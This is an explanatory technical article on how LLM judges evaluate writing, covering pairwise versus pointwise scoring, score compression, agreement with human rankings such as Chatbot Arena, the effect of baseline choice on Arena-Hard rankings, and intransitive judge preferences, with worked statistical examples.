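| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

All four judges did better on ordinary pairs when they compared the two responses, but better on misleading pairs when they scored each response separately. For GPT-4o, the difference between methods was small on both kinds of pairs. Judges have improved greatly since 2024, so the choice of method may now matter less on pairs like these.

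In one misleading pair, the user asks for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer lists many applications, and the other describes a single robot vacuum cleaner. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the list because it was broader, although the user had asked for one example. When it assessed each answer separately before choosing, it identified this problem and chose the vacuum cleaner.

Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer and chosen it anyway. They therefore had judges write a separate assessment of each answer before comparing the two, a step Arena-Hard doesn't include. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on misleading pairs from 36.1% to 54.2%, and GPT-4's from 77.7% to 80.9%. On a different set of ordinary pairs, it made almost no difference to GPT-4o's accuracy and lowered GPT-4o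 mini's by about 3 points.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied texts that differ only in tone. They used 400 requests with formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They took responses that followed every rule and made them sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without breaking any. They told the judges, four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, to consider only the formatting.

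The right verdict was therefore a tie. Judges that scored the two versions separately gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases. Judges that compared them declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt offered that option.

In a second experiment, the researchers took pairs of ordinary chatbot answers, recorded which one the judge preferred, and rewrote the other in one of the three tones. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases under comparison and 9% under scoring. This doesn't prove that scoring was more accurate, because these pairs have no verified right answer. Scores might also stay the same because they are too coarse to reflect a change.

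Another of their tests makes coarseness a less likely explanation. They paired a response that followed all three rules with a more assertive one that broke some of them. When the assertive response broke one or two rules, accuracy fell sharply under comparison but held steady under scoring, so the scores were sensitive enough to register the broken rules. However, formatting rules are easier to check than the quality of a summary, and the experiment didn't include the GPT models that evaluators often use as judges.

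The two sets of results are compatible because putting two texts side by side makes their differences more prominent, whether or not those differences matter. If one summary of the Omagh article explains the delay and another leaves it out, a direct comparison makes the omission easier to notice. If two summaries differ only in how confident they sound, the judge may choose based on confidence when it should call a tie.

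### Scores that bunch together

Judges often use only a small part of the scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of response pairs tied. In the same paper, GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs both by scoring each response and by comparing the two directly. When comparing directly, it nearly always picked one, and its choices recovered real differences between responses with tied scores.

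A stronger judge doesn't necessarily spread its scores more widely. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two models, Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, judge descriptions of simulated landings. Flash ranked the descriptions better than Flash-Lite but scored them worse, because it gave 731 of them a 9 and 274 a 0. Half of the pairs it had to separate by score were tied. The descriptions report what happened to a lander, so the result is more about how the judge uses the scale than how it judges writing quality.

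Zhong and colleagues found that scores also bunch together in more open-ended work. Besides comparing hypotheses, their judge scored them on six criteria from 1 to 5. In the scientific fields, at least 95% of the scores were 4 or higher, and the gap between the best and worst models was less than one point in every field. The comparison ratings spanned 345 to 490 points. They conclude that scoring compresses the differences by a factor of 430 to 725, but this factor means little because it divides points on one scale by points on another. Multiplying every comparison rating by ten would make the factor ten times larger without separating the models any better. The useful measure is the size of the gaps relative to the uncertainty in each score.

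Bunched scores can still separate models if each model has enough of them. In Lech Mazur's *LLM Creative Story‑Writing Benchmark V4*, seven LLMs grade short stories from 0 to 10 on 18 questions. Of the 23 models, 13 averaged between 8.07 and 8.51. Each average came from 2,796 grades, so the standard errors for these models were only 0.01 to 0.02. The 0.18-point gap between first-place GPT-5.2 and fifth-place Kimi K2 is about seven times its standard error. This ratio probably overstates the certainty, because seven grades of the same story aren't fully independent, but the gap is still informative.

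Some ties also reflect a real lack of difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini both score and compare two sets of answers. The average scores differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant. The judges still picked winners when they compared the answers, but on many of the closest questions, they changed their choices when they repeated the comparison. Forcing a choice can make a very weak preference look like a clear result.

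### Judges that use different scales

Mazur's results also show how much scores depend on the judge. One story received a 2.53 from one grader and a 7.98 from another. Leaving Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of the panel raised GPT-5's average from 8.43 to 8.63 and moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from seventh place to tenth. Readers therefore need to know which graders were on the panel to interpret an average of 8.4.

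Differences in leniency are easy to correct when every grader scores every model. Mazur publishes a second ranking that measures each score against the same grader's average and spread. GPT-5.2 is first in both rankings, though some models below it change places. Neither this correction nor comparison can remove disagreements about which stories are good. A win rate also depends on the judge, as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus showed by using the strong labels differently. Drift is mainly a reason not to mix results from different judges, whether they score answers or compare them.

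In April 2026, Mazur replaced the 0–10 scores with comparisons. Judges now read two stories that must include the same ten elements, such as a character, an object and a setting, and decide which is better and by how much. A statistical model combines these margins into one rating per model. Mazur justifies the change by saying that matching the elements makes the verdict depend on which story better meets the brief rather than on which model got an easier prompt. But models in the earlier version also wrote to shared prompts, so matching alone doesn't explain why comparison should be better than scoring. Mazur still considers absolute scores useful for diagnosis.

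According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, the new ratings can't be used in the research group's index of AI capabilities, which requires scores on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. The ratings are relative to the models in the pool, so a model's rating can change when others join or leave, even if its stories stay the same. Epoch AI therefore froze its data at the August 2025 leaderboard, which it calls the last release with absolute scores. However, V4 still used absolute scores and includes later models such as GPT-5.2.

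### What recent evaluations compare against

Comparison is now common for many kinds of writing, but it doesn't always use a single fixed baseline. In summarization, *Blind to the Human Touch* compared each machine summary with a human one, as the OpenAI team had done in 2020. Zhong and colleagues covered financial analysis, IT failures and safety investigations, and compared the models with each other and with the expert-derived hypotheses. Mazur's benchmark also compares models with each other. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, tested models on creative, business and everyday writing, including complex business documents and emails to landlords. Its human judges made more than 5,000 comparisons without knowing which model had written which text.

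None of these designs directly tests whether a developer's latest version is an improvement.

### Testing a new version against the old one

The natural baseline for that purpose is the version already in use. In EvalScope's *Arena Mode*, the user supplies several models' answers to the same prompts and chooses one model as the baseline. In its worked example, the baseline is a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. A version with 72 billion parameters wins 69.3% of the time (interval 56.0% to 81.5%), and one with 0.5 billion wins 4.7%.

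The interval is wide because the example has only 22 prompts. The result also depends heavily on the type of prompt. The largest model's win rate is 83.8% on the ten open requests, such as how to manage time better. It is 54.7% on the 12 questions with reference answers, such as the capital of France, because the judge has little basis for preferring one response when both are correct.

Arena-Hard instead compares both versions with a third model, which is less precise. Suppose the new version would win 55% of direct comparisons with the old one. On 500 independent prompts with no ties, the margin of error would be about 4.4 points, small enough to show that the new version is better. Now suppose the old version scores 50% against a separate baseline and the new one scores 55%. The difference is again 5 points, but its margin of error is about 6.2 points because both scores are uncertain.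 The developer would need roughly twice as many prompts to reach the same precision. Using the same prompts for both versions can recover some of the lost precision.

The indirect method also assumes that results against a third party predict the result of a direct comparison. The DPO experiment offers a rough check. DPO won 61% of comparisons against the Reddit references and PPO won 57%, which under the Bradley–Terry model implies that DPO should win 54% of direct comparisons with PPO. GPT-4 preferred DPO in 54% of them under the prompt used for the main results, although DPO's sampling settings differed slightly between the two tests. Human raters preferred DPO in 58%, with a margin of error of about 6 points based on 272 responses.

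Using the previous version as the baseline makes progress over several releases harder to measure, because the baseline changes each time. If version 2 beats version 1 in 55% of comparisons and version 3 beats version 2 by the same margin, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that version 3 would beat version 1 about 60% of the time. But the judge may have preferred version 2 for its accuracy and version 3 for its tone, in which case the prediction could be wrong. Checking it requires comparing versions 1 and 3 directly.

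## How well the scores agree with human preference

Developers use Arena-Hard to predict which models people will prefer, so the usual test is to compare its ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. In 2024 the two rankings were very similar, but a 2026 study of newer models found much weaker agreement. LLM judges also often disagree with people on individual comparisons, especially of creative writing.

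### Four measures

Li and colleagues judge a benchmark by four measures:

- Separability: the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. This needs no human data, so a benchmark could separate every pair and still put them all in the wrong order.
- Agreement with confidence: a pair scores +1 if the benchmark and the human votes both separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them. The measure is the average over pairs.
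- Rank correlation: the similarity of two rankings, where 1 means identical order. Spearman's version uses the difference between each model's two ranks. Kendall's tau is (C − D)/(C + D), where C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings and D the number in opposite orders.
- Pair-rank Brier score: the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the benchmark gives to one model being worse than another, and o is 1 if the human ranking agrees and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

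Suppose that voters clearly rank three models in the order A, B, C, and a benchmark gives them these scores:

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 54 to 62 |
| B | 51 | 47 to 55 |
| C | 49 | 45 to 53 |

Both rankings have the same order, so both rank correlations are 1. But A and C are the only pair whose intervals don't overlap, so separability and agreement with confidence are both 1/3. If the scores vary independently, the benchmark implies a 99% chance that A is better than B and a 76% chance that B is better than C. The Brier score is about 0.02, nearly all of it from the uncertainty about whether B or C is better.

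Suppose voters put C ahead of B. Spearman's correlation drops to 0.5 and Kendall's tau to 0.33, while the Brier score rises to 0.19. Agreement with confidence stays at 33%, because the benchmark never separated B from C. So rank correlation can fall sharply when two nearly equal models swap places, even if none of the benchmark's confident rankings were wrong.

MT-Bench rankings correlated highly with human preference, but the benchmark could confidently separate few models. Its Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena was 89.9%, but it scored only 26.6% on the "agreement with confidence" metric. It separated 43 of the 190 pairs among 20 models, while Arena-Hard separated 166.

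The published agreement figures don't quite fit the definition. Li and colleagues report 90.9% agreement for Arena-Hard, but human votes separated only 85.8% of pairs, and an average over all pairs can't exceed that share. They probably left out the pairs that the votes didn't separate. If so, the figure describes agreement only where the human preference is clear.

### What the 2024 figures compare

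Li and colleagues' headline figure for agreement with human preference is 98.6%, but they also report lower ones. The figures vary with which human votes they used and whether they applied style control for answer length and formatting. All four comparisons below use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and the same 20 models. The number of model pairs that the benchmark and the human votes put in opposite orders is calculated from Kendall's tau.

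| Arena-Hard scores | Human votes | Agreement with confidence | Spearman | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite orders, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | All English prompts | 90.9% | 93.2% | 80.0% | 19 |
| Unadjusted | Hard English prompts | 98.6% | 96.7% | 87.4% | 12 |
| Unadjusted | Hard English prompts, style-controlled | 94.4% | 94.9% | 85.3% | 14 |
| Style-controlled | Hard English prompts, style-controlled | 98.6% | 98.6% | 93.7% | 6 |

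The first row is the relevant one for predicting the general ranking. The last row is narrower and shows that the judge and the voters nearly agree about hard prompts once the effects of length and formatting are removed from both sets of preferences.

These results depended on the judge. Against the general English ranking, the Spearman correlation was 95.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only 77.0% with Claude 3 Opus and 70.5% with Llama 3 70B. Combining the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini raised the correlation to 96.5%.

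Agreement with human preference also depended on the choice of prompts. Li and colleagues drew two random sets of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena and judged each prompt once. The correlations were 64.7% and 72.5%, compared with 94.7% for Arena-Hard's prompts under the same procedure. Although random prompts are closer to what voters type, many are so easy that they don't separate the models.

The wide range of models tested made high agreement easier to reach. Scores against the baseline ran from 82.6% for GPT-4 Turbo down to 8.6% for Vicuna 33B, with margins of error of only one to three points, so most pairs were easy to rank. The results are weaker evidence of whether Arena-Hard can rank models that are close together, which a developer choosing between two versions needs to know.

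### Newer models

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) compared judges' rankings of 22 models on version 2.0 with Chatbot Arena's scores from September 2025. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, Kendall's tau averaged 0.480 across the 22 possible baselines. Tau varied with the baseline, and comparing every pair of models directly gave 0.495, only slightly above the average. This left about a quarter of the pairs in the opposite order from the human ranking, compared with a tenth in the first row of the 2024 table.

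The baseline rankings had an average correlation of 0.901 with the ranking from all pairs. The gap between the judge's preferences and the voters' is larger, so using a baseline is not the main reason for the weak agreement.

This doesn't show that Arena-Hard itself got worse, because the two studies differ in several ways:

- Models: the newer pool has no equivalent of Vicuna. It includes o3, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and its weakest members are still capable models.
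- Judges: the newer study used five open models, not GPT-4 Turbo or either of version 2.0's standard judges. When they compared every pair, tau ranged from 0.333 for the small Qwen3 8B to 0.514 for GPT-OSS 120B.
- Prompts: version 2.0 combines coding and mathematics with creative writing, while the human ranking covers everything that visitors ask.
- Scoring: the newer study ranked models without style control.

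The correlation is lower when the models in the pool are closely matched, even if nothing else changes. If a benchmark orders a pair correctly with probability p, that pair adds +1 to the count behind Kendall's tau with probability p and −1 otherwise, which averages 2p − 1. Models B and C in the earlier example are 2 points apart, so p is 0.76 and the average is 0.51. With the same margins of error, the average for two models 20 points apart would be almost exactly 1. A pool full of pairs like B and C will have a much lower tau than one full of large gaps, although the benchmark is equally precise in both. Uncertainty in the human ranking lowers tau further.

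Random variation between prompts can't explain all of the disagreement with the human ranking. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the analysis with samples of 50 to 750 prompts, and the all-pairs ranking's average correlation with the human ranking hardly changed. It should have risen as the samples grew if too few prompts were the problem. The judges seem to have preferred different things from the voters, or the prompts favoured different models. The results don't show which explanation is right, but adding more prompts of the same kind would fix neither problem.

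### Agreement on single verdicts

A judge can rank models correctly while getting many individual comparisons wrong. Suppose people prefer one model's answers on 60% of prompts, and a judge reverses a random fifth of those verdicts. The model's win rate becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%, so it still comes out ahead. But if the judge reverses a fifth of that model's wins and none of its losses, the win rate falls to 48% and the ranking flips. Averaging over many prompts keeps random errors like these from changing the ranking, but it doesn't correct errors that consistently favour one model.

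Agreement with individual votes is limited because people disagree with each other. If 70% of people prefer answer A, a judge that always picks A will match a randomly chosen voter 70% of the time, while two random voters will match each other only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A judge that sides with the majority can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

On MT-Bench, when Zheng and colleagues left out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 85% of comparisons of first-turn answers, and human raters agreed with each other on 81%. When ties were included, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 66%, and human raters agreed with each other on 63%. Agreement by chance is less likely with ties included, because guessing among three outcomes would be right about a third of the time instead of half.

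Recent judges do about as well on a harder task. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a site where people upload data, receive two complete analyses by unnamed AI models, and vote for the one they prefer. The researchers gave 500 of these pairs to three judges released in 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the human vote on 66.2% of pairs, MiMo V2.6 Pro on 66.6%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 67.2%.

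The three judges agreed with the votes almost equally often, but their rankings of the 12 models differed in how closely they matched the human ranking, with Spearman correlations of 0.643 for Claude, 0.538 for MiMo and 0.455 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of this spread is probably chance, because the 500 comparisons average fewer than eight per pair of models. Still, a judge's agreement with single votes poorly predicts how well it will rank models.

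Some of the disagreements between people and the judges were systematic. When one report had more figures, people chose it 69.7% of the time and the judges 56.7%. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct one in 15 of these pairs, while the individual judges chose it in 25 to 29. This shows that the two groups can weigh presentation and method differently, and averaging won't remove that kind of difference. It doesn't prove that people were wrong, because the judges themselves had decided which report was more correct.

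### Creative writing

For Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, the judge has to assess qualities such as originality and style, with no correct answer to check against. Researchers have used two collections of human preferences to test whether LLM judges can do this.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. Each of its 2,480 test pairs consists of stories written for the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as better. Every story had at least 10 upvotes, and the two totals had to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later post, so that it couldn't have won just by being visible for longer. The longer story had won in 65% of the original pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

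Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose judge the researchers tested, agreed with the upvotes 73% of the time, and small open models agreed 56% to 60% of the time. Models they trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%, but that advantage may not carry over to stories written by language models. For each of 40 prompts, one of the trained models picked the best and worst of the stories that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had written. Crowd workers who compared the two stories preferred the one the model had rated best only 56.4% of the time.

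*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test, WritingPreferenceBench. It has 1,800 pairs of model-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from poetry to product manuals. The researchers first removed texts with obvious errors. Trained raters then scored the rest from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (creative work of publishable quality). The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three raters agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different.

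On these pairs, 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%, barely better than guessing. Doubao 1.5 Pro had the best result, 68.7% on the English pairs. OpenAI's o3 is strong in mathematics and coding but judged style poorly, scoring 48.1% on the same pairs.

Results also varied by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 80.0% of the English poetry pairs but 34.8% of the English script pairs. Each of these genres has only 20 to 40 pairs, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

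The two benchmarks use different kinds of pairs, which may account for much of the gap between 73% and 53.9%. Texts in a LitBench pair can differ in any aspect of quality that affects upvotes, such as confusing plots or odd wording. WritingPreferenceBench removes the plainly defective texts, so choosing between the rest is mostly a matter of taste. Everyday creative writing differs in both ways, so a judge's accuracy there could fall between the two results.

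Newer judges have not clearly done better on WritingPreferenceBench. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge configurations on a sample of 263 pairs and averaged the results over both answer orders. GPT-5.2 was right 52.7% of the time, Kimi K2.6 55.9% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. The best result, 63.9%, came from Qwen3-32B, an older and smaller model. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the ranking of these judges is uncertain, and GPT-5.2's score is consistent with guessing. Stronger models released since then may do better.

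Researchers also disagree about whether a judge should explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, as Arena-Hard requires. In LitBench, training a judge to write out its reasoning lowered its accuracy to 72%. The best model on WritingPreferenceBench, a small one trained for judging, reasons first and got 81.8% of the English pairs right. But two similar models that also reason first got only 57% and 63%, so reasoning probably doesn't explain the best model's higher score.

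A judge with 60% accuracy on close pairs could still rank models correctly on creative writing over 250 prompts if its errors were random. But its accuracy varies between genres, which suggests the errors may not be random. Before relying on a creative-writing win rate, evaluators should compare the judge's choices with human preferences on the kind of writing they care about.

### Are human votes the right standard?

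All of these figures use people's preferences as the correct answer. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that this standard is unreliable. They had people compare answers of similar quality in both orders, and 33.2% of the verdicts on complex tasks were inconsistent. People can also miss errors in long answers or prefer answers that confirm a false belief.

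The weaknesses of human votes matter most on technical prompts. Li and colleagues say that judging Arena-Hard's questions takes expert knowledge, but a Chatbot Arena voter may be asking because they don't know the answer. If the LLM judge spots an error that the voter missed, its correct verdict lowers its measured agreement with human preference. Chiang and colleagues compared a sample of Chatbot Arena votes with expert judgments and found agreement of 72% to 83%, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The votes are therefore informative about quality, but not equivalent to expert review.

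Upvotes are an even weaker signal. Ying and colleagues criticize LitBench for confusing preference with popularity and timing. Its pairing rule partly corrects for timing, but Fein and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes may also reflect the community's norms.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), the best-known criticism of Chatbot Arena, reported that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the highest score favours lucky results as well as good models. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would be on average about two standard errors above their true level.

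LMArena, which runs the site, replied that any developer may submit models for testing, and that one company submitting more is not unfair to others. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models that nobody else could try. Equal access addresses the charge of favouritism but doesn't solve the statistical problem. New votes on the released model should gradually correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the developer used private tests to find the style voters like, since new voters will like it too.

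A ranking distorted in this way is a less reliable standard for judging Arena-Hard. Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on Chatbot Arena data about doubled its win rate on Arena-Hard's prompts. Since those prompts come from Chatbot Arena, a developer who tunes a model to the site can inflate both scores at once, and the agreement between them will still look good.

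## How the choice of baseline changes the ranking

Arena-Hard ranks candidates by their results against the baseline, so its rankings depend on two assumptions. The first is that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers candidate X to the baseline and the baseline to candidate Y, it also prefers X to Y. The second is that better candidates get clearly better results against the baseline. If the baseline won every comparison, every candidate would score 0%, however much the candidates differed.

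Neither assumption holds fully. The evidence so far suggests that poor separation distorts rankings more than intransitive preferences do. Choosing a baseline about as strong as the candidates avoids much of the distortion from poor separation.

### Middling baselines give the best rankings

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of their 22 models as the baseline in turn. Their five judges made 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, the researchers treated the ranking from all pairs as the standard and measured how closely each baseline's ranking matched it. The table shows six of the baselines, with DeepSeek-v3 as the judge. The last column is calculated from tau.

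| Baseline | Kendall's tau with the all-pairs ranking | Pairs in the opposite order, out of 231 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 5 |
| o3-mini | 0.948 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.913 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.879 | 14 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 20 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 21 |

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest model in the pool, and Llama 4 Maverick was near the bottom. Tau was highest for baselines in the middle of the ranking and lower for those near the top or bottom. All five judges produced their worst ranking with o3 as the baseline, whether the standard was the all-pairs ranking or Chatbot Arena's. When GPT-OSS 120B was the judge, using o3 as the baseline put 39 pairs of models in the opposite order.

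The pattern also appeared in a test of 11 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, both mid-ranked models, had a tau of 0.964, while Falcon 40B, a weak older model, had only 0.600. AlpacaEval's own baseline is a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the preview version in this test had the second-lowest tau, 0.782.

A baseline can work better with one judge than with another. With o3-mini as the baseline, tau fell from 0.948 to 0.853 when GPT-OSS 20B was the judge, which means that 17 pairs of models were in the opposite order instead of 6.

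Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the baseline matters about as much as the judge. The best and worst baselines differed by about 0.2 to 0.3 in tau correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking, depending on the judge. The best and worst judges differed by 0.18 when they compared every pair. These ranges somewhat exaggerate the baseline's importance, because there were 22 baselines and only five judges, and the extremes of a larger group are usually further apart. But the standard deviations are also similar, at about 0.06 across baselines with DeepSeek-v3 as the judge and 0.07 across judges.

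### Prompts that tell two candidates apart

A very strong baseline is a poor choice because the models being compared then all get the same result on most prompts. For example, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two candidates if the judge gives them different verdicts against the baseline. Suppose there are 21 candidates and the judge records only wins and losses. If 10 candidates beat the baseline on a prompt and 11 lose, the prompt is informative for 10 × 11 = 110 of the 210 pairs of candidates. If one wins and 20 lose, it is informative for only 20 pairs, and if all 21 lose, it is informative for none. A baseline in the middle of the field therefore makes prompts informative for the most pairs.

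Arena-Hard's five labels recover some of the lost information, because one candidate may lose slightly on a prompt where another loses significantly. With o3 as the baseline, a prompt was informative for 45% of pairs on average, even though o3 won outright on two-thirds of prompts. The highest average was 61%, with o3-mini as the baseline. Across the 22 baselines, informativeness explained about 59% of the variation in how well the rankings matched the all-pairs ranking. The link is imperfect partly because two verdicts can differ by chance, so an inconsistent judge would make more prompts look informative.

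This measure makes it possible to work out how many prompts a comparison needs. Take only the informative prompts and count how often each candidate did better. If the candidates were equally good, each would do better on about half. Suppose the true split is 55–45, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting it with a one-sided test that has a 5% false-positive rate. The required number of informative prompts is

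n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 617.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-positive rate, the 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.05 is the difference between 55% and 50%. Dividing n by the share of informative prompts gives the total number of prompts. With o3 as the baseline, that is 617/0.45, or about 1,372.

| Split on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3-mini as baseline | Total with o3 as baseline |
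|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60–40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65–35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70–30 | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Version 2.0 has enough prompts to detect a 60–40 split with either baseline, but too few to detect a 55–45 split, even with the most informative of the 22 baselines. A one-sided test is also lenient, because it assumes the developer knows in advance which candidate should be better. A two-sided test needs 783 informative prompts to detect a 55–45 split, or about 1,740 prompts in total with o3.

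These totals are approximate because they use an average informativeness for all pairs and assume that the split stays the same whichever baseline the developer picks. A test that also uses the size of each difference needs fewer prompts. In a simulation with 54% of prompts informative, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that simple counting needed 1,143 prompts and such a test needed 930, which is still more than version 2.0 has.

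Adding prompts doesn't fully make up for a bad baseline. As the number of prompts grew, the average baseline's agreement with the human ranking rose until it almost matched that of the all-pairs ranking, at around 600 prompts. With o3 as the baseline, agreement stayed far lower. One possible reason is that the ranking then depends heavily on the minority of prompts where other models can beat o3, which may not be typical of the rest.

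### Ceilings and floors

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results support using o3-mini as the baseline for version 2.0's hard prompts, at least for models from around early 2025. But o3-mini ranks closer to the bottom when the candidates are stronger. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists o3 at 86.8% on the hard prompts, where o3-mini is fixed at 50%, and at 92.4% on the creative-writing prompts. In NVIDIA's 2026 benchmark table for Nemotron 3 Super, reprinted by VentureBeat, the open model GPT-OSS 120B scores 90.3% on version 2.0. Nemotron 3 Super scores 73.9% and Qwen3.5-122B scores 75.2%, so the 100% ceiling doesn't yet affect every new model.

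Because differences in strength shrink to small differences in score near the ceiling, developers need more prompts to detect them. Suppose a new model would beat an old one in 55% of direct comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their scores depend on the strength of the baseline:

| Old model's score | New model's score | Prompts needed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 1 |
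| 90% | 91.7% | 3.0 |
| 95% | 95.9% | 5.8 |

The calculation in the last column treats the two models' results as independent and counts every win equally. Scores near 95% vary less from sample to sample, but the gap between the models shrinks faster than the variation does. A developer whose models score in the mid-90s therefore needs almost six times as many prompts to detect the same improvement.

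Published confidence intervals can hide this problem because they also get narrower near the ceiling. In the same hard-prompt results, o3's interval is 2.2 points wide. The interval for o3-mini-high, which is o3-mini set to reason for longer, is 3.8 points wide around a score of 66.1%. When both intervals are converted to Bradley–Terry strengths, o3's is slightly wider, at about 0.20 compared with 0.17.

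Weak models have the same problem at the low end of the scale. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the version 2.0 scores of 12 models range from 0.6% to 12.0%, and nine fall between 1.9% and 5.9%. These models lose nearly every comparison, so their order depends on a small number of prompts. A weaker baseline would separate them better.

### A cycle need not be a mistake

Even a baseline in the middle of the field can produce a misleading ranking if the judge's preferences are intransitive. In the simplest case, a cycle, the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

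A cycle looks like an error, but a judge can produce one by applying a reasonable rule correctly. Suppose three summaries of the Omagh article have these scores, where 3 is best:

| Summary | Accuracy | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A judge compares three summaries in pairs on accuracy, coverage and conciseness, and picks whichever is better on more of these criteria. Summary A beats B on accuracy and conciseness, B beats C on accuracy and coverage, and C beats A on coverage and conciseness. Each verdict is correct under the judge's rule, but no ranking of the summaries is consistent with all three verdicts.

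When A is the baseline, C ranks above B because C beats A and B loses to A, although the judge prefers B to C in a direct comparison. If B or C is the baseline instead, the other two summaries also rank in the opposite order from their direct comparison.

A judge that added up the scores with fixed weights could never produce a cycle, because totals can always be ranked. With equal weights, these three summaries would tie at 6. But Arena-Hard's instructions don't set weights, so the judge may give more weight to accuracy in one comparison and to conciseness in the next.

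Cycles can also appear in win rates when no individual prompt has one. For example, instead of the three criteria in the table, a prompt set could have equal numbers of coding, mathematics and creative writing prompts. If the judge always ranks the models A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on mathematics and C, A, B on creative writing, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two-thirds of prompts. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly argues that a mixture of several consistent orderings can make models' choices between items look incoherent.

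### How often judges' preferences cycle

Arena-Hard's own results can't reveal a cycle, because finding one requires comparisons between all three models. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) made those comparisons for 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it assigned to preferring each answer. They treated averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties.

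The table shows, for four sets of three models, the share of prompts on which the judge's preferences were inconsistent. The last column leaves out the tie rule, so almost all the inconsistencies it counts are true cycles.

| Models | How they compare | Inconsistent, with ties | Inconsistent, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | One much stronger | 5.96% | 1.24% |
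| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | One much weaker | 3.98% | 0.99% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4-0314 | All similar | 8.45% | 2.86% |

The figures with ties include cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. These cases are not really contradictory, because two differences too small for the judge to detect can add up to one it can detect. The last column is therefore the better measure of cycles, and its values are low. A judge tossing a coin would produce a cycle on 25% of prompts, since two of the eight possible outcomes for three comparisons are cycles.

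Both columns are highest for the three similar models, which are the hardest for a leaderboard to rank. For 67 of the 68 inconsistent prompts among those models, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one preference. Most of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from close calls, not from stable cycles like the one between the three summaries.

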